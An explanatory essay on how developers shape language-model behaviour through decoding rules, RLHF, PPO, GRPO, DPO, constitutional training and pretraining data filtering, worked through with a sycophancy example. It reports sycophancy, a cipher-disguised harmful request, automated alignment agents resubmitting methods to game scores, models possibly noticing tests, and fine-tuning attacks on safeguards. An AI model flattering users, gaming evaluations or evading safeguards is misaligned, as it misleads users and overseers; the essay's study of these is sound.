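# Methods for shaping language model behaviour at training time and at decoding time

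## How a language model writes, and where its behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their developers often want to change the replies, for example to make them more accurate or less helpful to someone building a weapon. They can train the model further, change how it picks each next word, put instructions before the conversation, or leave the model unchanged and tell users about its faults.

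Training-time methods change the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions. Decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged and act while the model produces a reply. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between updating a model's parameters (another word for weights) and improving its outputs without changing the parameters.

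Sycophancy is a good test case for all of these methods. It is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

### From text to the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a user pastes in a mathematical proof that contains a mistake and asks whether it is right. For simplicity, assume the reply can begin with only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", although a real model has tens of thousands of tokens or more. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "Maybe". These invented numbers describe a sycophantic model, since "Yes" has the highest score but is the wrong answer.

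A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely.

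Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into text. If the program that runs the model always chose the most likely token, every user with this flawed proof would get "Yes". More often, the program samples a token at random according to the probabilities, so about 67 users in 100 would get "Yes", 24 "No" and 9 "Maybe". It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. An early token therefore affects the rest of the reply, because everything after "Yes" continues a reply that has already approved the proof. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and developers cannot turn this off in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The program adds those reasoning tokens to the text too, so the logits for "Yes" and "No" depend on them.

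Temperature controls how random sampling is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes. Two other common settings remove the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k at 2, or p at 0.9, "Maybe" is removed and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" become 0.73 and 0.27.

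Outside developers do not always get these controls. EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026) reported in October that the newest version of the API that other companies' software uses to call Claude rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k. That version samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

### Changing the probabilities directly

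A decoding rule is any rule the program follows to turn the model's output into text. Temperature and top-k are decoding rules that treat all tokens alike. A rule against sycophancy could instead subtract 2 from the logit of "Yes". The logits for "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" are then 0, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. "No" is now the most likely answer, but about one user in five still gets "Yes". A stricter rule would set the probability of "Yes" to zero, which leaves 0.73 for "No" and 0.27 for "Maybe".

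Neither rule depends on the proof. If the next user's proof is sound, the same subtraction pushes the model towards a wrong "No", so a useful rule needs a way to determine when to penalise "Yes".

It helps to have a measure of how far a change has moved the model. The usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which compares two probability distributions:

KL(new, old) = sum over tokens of P_new × ln(P_new / P_old)

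After the subtraction, "No" and "Maybe" are each 2.35 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of 2.35 is 0.856. "Yes" is about a third as likely as before, and the logarithm of that ratio is −1.144. Weighting these logarithms by the new probabilities and adding them gives a divergence of 0.788 × 0.856 − 0.212 × 1.144, or about 0.43 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Forbidding "Yes" gives a divergence of 1.09 nats, about two and a half times that of the subtraction.

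The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With old and new swapped, it is 0.47 nats for the subtraction. For the ban it is infinite, because the old model sometimes wrote a token that the new one never writes. The divergences at each token add up over a whole reply. During training, developers penalise this total to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model, which is the model before the change.

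### Where the logits come from

Nobody types in a model's logits. They come out of the weights, and training sets the weights in stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model processes a huge body of text and predicts the next token at each position. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as maximising the sum of ln P(next token, given all the tokens before it). Say the training text has "No" where the model gave it a probability of 0.24. The logarithm is about −1.41, and a training step adjusts the weights to bring it closer to zero. The step pushes the logit of "No" up in proportion to 0.76, the gap between its probability and 1, and pushes the logits of "Yes" and "Maybe" down in proportion to their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. One such step changes very little, but a pretraining run covers trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on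 a family of openly documented models, reports up to 5.9 trillion.

The next stage, midtraining, is a newer idea. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. The model still learns to predict the next token, and the text is still mostly documents, but it is more specialised, with more code and mathematics and some material laid out as instructions, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. In Olmo 3, midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as widespread in leading systems.

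Before post-training, a model continues documents well but is an unreliable assistant. If asked about a proof, it might write a second question, as in an exam paper, instead of answering. Post-training teaches it to answer. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) has three phases, in a typical order.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example conversations that show the wanted reply. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. Commonly only the assistant's tokens count towards the objective, as they did when *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. An example in which the assistant answers "No" and points to the faulty line raises the logit of "No" for prompts of that kind.
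- **Preference training** uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. The recipe's method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In the example "Yes" starts out 2.7 times as likely as "No", and pairs that favour "No" push that ratio down. If the people who mark the pairs prefer to hear that their proofs are right, the same method pushes it up.
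- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model write its own replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the score. It can come from a reward model, a second model trained to score replies as a human judge would, or from a fixed rule that compares the reply with a known answer. The rule suits mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the result.

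The KL penalty usually appears in the RL phase. The OLMo 2 rerun multiplied the checker's score by 10 and applied a penalty of 0.01 per nat of divergence. If "No" gets a full score in the example and the other two tokens get nothing, moving from the original probabilities to the ones after the subtraction raises the average reward from 2.4 to 5.8, while the penalty for the 0.43 nats of divergence is 0.004. A penalty that small leaves the model free to move far from its original probabilities where the reward is large.

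### Prompts and activations

A prompt changes the logits but not the weights, because the model computes the logits from all the text it is given. The system prompt is the part of that text that the developer or deployer writes and places before the conversation. An instruction to point out errors bluntly might shift the logits in the example from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, which would swap the chances of "Yes" and "No". It might also have a smaller effect, since the person writing the instruction chooses its words and cannot set the logits directly.

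System prompts for consumer chatbots can be long and specific. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps. One passage Willison quotes describes a suspension of access to two Claude models in June 2026. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice", in the prompt's words.

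To turn text into logits, a model computes activations, which are lists of numbers produced afresh for each piece of text, layer by layer. The last list determines the logits. Suppose it holds just two numbers, 2 and 1, and the weights copy the first to the logit of "Yes" and the second to the logit of "No", leaving "Maybe" at 0. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, as before. Someone with access to the running model's activations could subtract 2 from the first one, changing the logits to 0, 1 and 0, as the decoding rule did. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations in this way to strengthen or weaken a trait. In a real model the list has thousands of numbers, and the edit often goes in at a middle layer, with much of the computation still to follow, so its effect on any one token is much harder to predict.

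The weight that copies the first activation is 1, and training could produce the same result by changing it to 0. But the model uses that weight in every conversation. If another user's sound proof produced activations of 3 and 0, the old weight would give "Yes" a logit of 3, while the new one would give it 0, the same as "No" and "Maybe". Real training changes billions of weights using many examples, including some where "Yes" is correct, so it can teach a model to tell the cases apart.

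A disclosure label does not change any of these numbers. If the chatbot carries a notice that it tends to agree with people, 67 users in 100 still get "Yes", but the notice is meant to prompt some of them to check the proof.

### Seven approaches

Which methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) group methods that leave the model's weights unchanged by whether they act before, during or after decoding. They note that changes to the prompt work even on closed commercial models, while methods that act during decoding often need access to the model's internals.

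| Approach | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback after pretraining | The weights | The weights, plus example replies, preferences or a way to score replies |
| Shaping behaviour during pretraining | The weights, through the choice of documents | Control of the early training run |
| Scoring candidate words or replies during decoding | Which token or reply wins | A scorer, and the logits if it works token by token |
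| Hard rules on output | Which outputs the system allows | Control of the decoding program or of the finished text |
| Editing internal activations | Numbers inside the running model | The model's internals |
| Instructions in the prompt | The text that the model starts from | Ordinary access |
| Disclosure labels and warnings | What the user knows | Control of the product's interface |

Most deployed systems combine several of these methods. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a well-documented example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company filtered the training data and then did substantial post-training. Tests still found worse responses than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt on Anthropic's own site largely corrected these, and the company said it was working on a fix in training for future releases. Classifiers,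 which are programs that sort text into categories, also detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, which is offered to vetted partners, has the same weights with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in November.

Developers combine these approaches, so the advocates of each mostly argue over which one should be the main method. They disagree about which has the largest effect on behaviour, how much computing it takes, and how much it lowers the quality of the replies. They also disagree about whether trained behaviour holds up in situations that the training never covered, and about what else a method changes besides the intended behaviour, as in the case of the user with the sound proof.

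## The case for training with feedback after pretraining

The main attraction of post-training is that it changes a model's default behaviour. Its effects are in the weights, so they reach every conversation, even when a company building on the model writes a poor system prompt or none at all. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT, gave somewhat more truthful answers than GPT-3, the pretrained model they started from, without any instruction to tell the truth.

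Training also adds no computation per query, because the new weights need the same amount for each token as the old ones. A long system prompt adds text that the model must process in every conversation. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, which multiplies the computation needed to write a reply by n.

Anthropic's argument is mostly about judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, compare clear rules with values that a model applies case by case. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to see and make manipulation harder, but they object that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". The decoding rule against "Yes" was a small example, because it made no allowance for a sound proof.

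Askell and colleagues have the same worry about training a model to follow rules. They suggest that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might pick up a broader habit of putting its own protection ahead of the user's interests. So they keep few absolute rules and try to explain the reasons for them. They also concede that training is far from perfect and that any given model could have harmful values.

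### Demonstrations and comparisons

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 hired contractors write the kind of replies it wanted. It then used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts to teach GPT-3 to imitate those replies.

Demonstrations are limited because people can often recognise a good reply more easily than they can write one, and because a model can't learn from a good example which of two mediocre replies is worse. So the contractors also ranked the models' replies, four to nine at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs.

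The comparisons train the reward model, whose score for each reply is a single number, r. OpenAI built it from a fine-tuned model by replacing the last layer. To connect the numbers to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is softmax over two replies instead of three tokens, and again only the difference matters. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

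Suppose the reward model gives "Yes" a reward of 1 and "No" a reward of 0, and a contractor prefers "No". These rewards imply a probability of 0.27 for that choice. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. A training step raises the reward for "No" and lowers the reward for "Yes", each in proportion to 0.73, the gap between 0.27 and 1. If the two rewards eventually swap, the loss on this pair falls to 0.31.

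The result is an estimate of what a particular group of people prefer. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split them into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The reward models generalised decently, but the test covered only OpenAI's contractors. Ouyang and colleagues say they were fitting the model to their contractors' preferences and their own instructions to those contractors, not to human values in general.

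### The objective and its solution

The next step is to train the language model to earn high rewards. With no limit on how far it can move, it may end up writing odd text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, a problem known as over-optimisation. The KL penalty guards against this, with the model after supervised fine-tuning usually serving as the reference model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

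The number β (beta) sets the price of each nat of divergence. This objective has an exact solution, and much of the field builds on it. For a single prompt, write P(y) for the new model's probability of reply y and P_ref(y) for the reference model's. The objective is then

sum over y of P(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P_ref(y))

Since r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

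−β × sum over y of P(y) × ln[ P(y) / (P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The terms P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum and divide by it:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(P, P*). Z does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when P equals P*. The ideal trained model therefore gives each reply its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

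Suppose a blunt, correct reply has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.10, and the only alternative is a flattering reply with a reward of 0. At a β of 0.5, the blunt reply's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, and rises from 0.10 to 0.739. The flattering reply's weight stays at 0.90, so the blunt reply's new probability is 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. At a β of 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6 and the probability is about 0.86. Halving β therefore nearly doubles the blunt reply's probability, but it also increases the divergence from the reference almost fourfold, from 0.41 to 1.58 nats.

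The formula also shows why training on demonstrations comes first. A reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, a very rare reply is nearly as hard to make more likely, because the model seldom writes it and so seldom gets a score for it.

On a log scale, the solution adds reward/β to each reply's score. For a one-token reply, a reward of −1 for "Yes" at a β of 0.5 subtracts 2 from its logit, exactly as the decoding rule did. But a reward can also depend on the proof, which the simple rule ignored. Decoding with a good scorer could target the same distribution. Training requires a lot of computation once, while scoring requires a smaller amount for every reply.

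### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train InstructGPT. The current model generates replies, and the reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward at each point in the reply. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

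PPO also limits each update through clipping. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model generated it. The KL penalty instead limits the total drift over the run.

The value model is expensive. It is typically about as large as the model in training, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, points out. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished reply. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops it. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and each reply's advantage is

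(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight replies, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct replies get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If only one reply were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the reward would not change the model.

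GRPO saves memory but needs more samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run it with far more replies per prompt than other methods. DeepSeek used 64 replies for each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on a test of school mathematics and 51.7% on a harder test of competition problems. The model also improved on mathematics tests that this stage of training had not targeted.

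GRPO also works with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). This requires neither preference labels nor an estimate of human taste, which could be wrong. Some developers then omit the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with tools. This is equivalent to setting β to zero, where the ideal model puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. Omitting the penalty seems easier to defend when the reward checks the answer than when it estimates what people like.

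Checkable answers can address only part of the problem of sycophancy. If the training set contains proofs known to be sound or flawed, a program can check whether the model judged them correctly, but it can't check the model's judgment of whether a user's poem is good.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and reinforcement learning. They start from the solution above and solve it for the reward:

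r(y) = β × ln(P*(y) / P_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

So any trained model implies a set of rewards, namely the ones for which it would be the ideal solution. Z still looks like an obstacle. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Write w for the reply that the rater preferred and l for the other. The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

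loss = −ln σ( β × ln(P(w) / P_ref(w)) − β × ln(P(l) / P_ref(l)) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). It is the reward model's loss with the implied rewards put in.

For a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Yes", with a β of 0.5, the loss starts at 0.69 because the new model equals the reference model and both logarithms are zero. If training moves "Yes" from 0.67 to 0.21 and "No" from 0.24 to 0.58, as the decoding rule did, the logarithms become −1.144 and 0.856. The gap between them is 2, which β reduces to 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The pushes also shrink, because the factor that scales them falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this shrinking could make the model degenerate.

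On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run because it generates no replies during training. However, its preference pairs usually come from an earlier version of the model, so they become less representative of the model's replies as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of using older data with a related method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Fresh answers from the current model and old answers from the starting model worked about equally well early in training, but the fresh ones were clearly better later on. Another weakness of DPO is that if the labels for a prompt all go one way, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens, with no natural stopping point.

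### Feedback from written principles

All of these methods need a person or a model to make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model. They wanted the goals of training to be readable and to be able to change them without collecting new human labels each time. They used roughly ten written principles for harmlessness, where earlier work had used tens of thousands of labels.

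Their method has two stages. In the first, the researchers ask a helpful model for something harmful, such as help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it complies. They then prompt it to criticise its reply under one of the principles and rewrite it, and they can repeat this with other principles. Supervised fine-tuning on the final rewrites produces a less harmful model. In the second stage, that model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as before.

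Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmlessness, partly because it explained its objections while the older assistants dodged sensitive questions. The older assistants did this because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that handing more of the judging to AI will make the decisions harder to see.

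OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises this design. The principles help produce the labels, but the model being trained never sees their text and has to infer them from examples. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, had a model reason about the policy and reply, and then deleted the system prompt from the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining data taught the model to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy. In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-swapping cipher. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, goes through the policy and refuses.

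Deliberative alignment weakens the claim that training adds no work per query, because the model spends reasoning tokens on the policy, but the developer doesn't have to put the policy in every prompt. It also may not remove all the old behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the underlying base model.

RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes Anthropic's 2022 constitution as a list of principles to sample from during training. Its successor explains who Claude should be and why, and Anthropic has confirmed that it uses supervised training on that document. Anthropic has also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, which is relevant to whether behaviour carries over to new situations. When Anthropic researchers tested models on difficult scenarios, they found contradictions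 and ambiguities in a long specification of this kind, and training cannot resolve questions that the text leaves open.

### The same text in the weights or in the prompt

If a company has written down how its model should behave, it could train the model to follow that text or paste the text into the system prompt. A clean test would compare the two methods using the same text and the same starting model, but the available evidence is less direct.

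In the best-known comparison, which is an old one, OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt containing examples of good behaviour, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the reward model was used to choose among them. So about two hours of prompt writing cut InstructGPT's lead over an even split from 35 percentage points to 21. Even so, contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, whether or not GPT-3 had the prompt.

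That was strong evidence for training in 2022, but it does not settle the question now. GPT-3 had not been trained as an assistant, so it followed instructions poorly. The choice today is whether to train or prompt a model that already follows instructions well. The prompt in the test also consisted of examples rather than a specification.

InstructGPT also showed an early form of sycophancy. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. If so, training had made helpfulness a default habit, which is the advantage claimed for training, but that habit was wrong for this question.

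More recent work tests prompting and training separately. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives models behavioural and safety specifications when they answer and takes them through three steps of deliberation. The plain model did worst, and leaving out any step lowered the scores. This supports prompting over doing nothing, but the experiment varied the prompting steps, not the training. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, but these differ from o1 in much more than whether they learned the policy.

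*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* checks models against their own developers' documents. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's specification fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers could not tell whether these large improvements came from training on the documents, better post-training overall, or models noticing they were being tested. I think these results show only that trained models follow written specifications increasingly well. It is still unclear how much a prompt with the same text would achieve.

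### How much the choice of algorithm matters

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four preference methods, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, on the same small model, LLaMA-7B. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and needs no reference model. The paper also tested best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version wrongly answered at a temperature of 1. The first column uses prompts like those in training, and the other two use prompts from other datasets.

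| Method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The supervised model in the first row had seen no safety data, so it is not a fair baseline. Comparing the four training methods with each other is more informative, because all four started from the same model and the same pool of preference data. On DataAdvisor prompts, the model trained with ORPO answered 46% of harmful requests, while the one trained with PPO answered 2%. The results were much closer on familiar prompts, so a developer who tested only on those would miss most of the difference.

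PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, but training with it worked far better here than using it to choose among finished replies. Best-of-16 can help only if the original model sometimes writes a refusal.

No method wrongly refused more than 9% of harmless requests, and the rate was usually under 2%, so these gains did not come from refusing everything. Janiak and colleagues did have to tune PPO for this, setting its penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point.

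No method was best on every measure. DPO and KTO stayed the most factually accurate on unfamiliar prompts, but DPO tended to write long replies, and PPO was better at being brief while still offering useful alternatives when it refused. The brevity scores are not very reliable, because the larger language model used as the judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of harmful acceptances but only 63% of judgements about conciseness. Both model families in the study were also small and old by 2026 standards, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

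### Labels, compute and slow iteration

Training InstructGPT took relatively little compute. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. The full reinforcement learning version took 60, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure excludes the contractors' work. It also dates from 2022, before training with long reasoning and 64 samples per question, so it is a poor guide to how much compute such training uses now.

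Labels have been the more persistent cost. OpenAI needed comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and mostly paid only one contractor to judge each comparison. Published recipes since then have used far more. Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, and Tülu 3, which is openly documented, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Iteration is also slow. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but changing the training requires new data, a new run and new tests for side effects.

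AI systems may now be able to do much of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Each attempt trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program scored the results.

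A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, a model that goes from 60% to 70% on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so the overall score is zero if any one test shows no progress. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

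For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They helped in almost every case in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which were run with an auditing tool called Petri. The variety of tests mattered because optimising against a single test did not produce results that generalised.

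The agents also beat 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method did better on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%. But the researchers could not run their ideas and revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence of the value of cheap trial and error than of who has better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

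Sycophancy was harder to fix. In 98% of the agents' methods, the small model wrote its own non-sycophantic answers and was then trained on them. In runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the intact version closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

A final experiment tried to reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training on alignment but little of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on around 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released model, which had the full programme, scored 72%. That is far fewer examples than the hundreds of thousands of labels in published recipes, but those recipes had much broader aims than correcting these ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit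 that produced the score.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they report came from cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a more serious concern, that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. This danger is somewhat smaller for the ten failures because good tests for them already exist. Agents have nothing to optimise when nobody has learned to measure a failure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using one early in a long training run.

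## The case for shaping behaviour during pretraining

Advocates of shaping behaviour during pretraining doubt that later training changes a model very deeply. A model forms its habits from an enormous body of text, and post-training uses comparatively little text to change them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards what they had learned in pretraining.

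The starting point also matters because the formula for the ideal trained model scales each reply's original probability. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of a blunt, correct reply from 0.10 to about 0.45. If pretraining had given that reply a probability of 0.50, the same reward would have raised it to 0.88. The flattering reply would still have some probability in both cases, so a clever prompt or another round of training could make it likely again.

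A developer can remove unwanted text from the pretraining data, rewrite it, label it so that the model learns to tell good from bad, or add documents that show the wanted behaviour.

### Removing unwanted text

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew little of the biology useful for making weapons. They tested the model's knowledge with a public set of questions on related but harmless biology.

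The filter has two steps. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms and flags those with two or more. The rest, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier then reads the flagged documents and discards those too close to the topic. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Both main filtered models were pretrained without any of the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the total, but for one of them the classifier was used to add harmless flagged documents back for the last 50 billion tokens.

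Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on the biology questions when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. They showed no clear loss in other subjects. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, did about as well.

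The two methods differed much more once the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the biology text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. This fits the wrapper idea well, since circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that the filtered models mostly lacked.

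The protection from filtering has limits. The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker with the same equipment could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the biology dataset and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt, and they did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

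Filtering also seems to work less well on habits than on knowledge. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues filtered out toxic or harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because those come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If so, deleting flattering text would probably do little to reduce sycophancy, because agreeing with a user doesn't require precise knowledge either.

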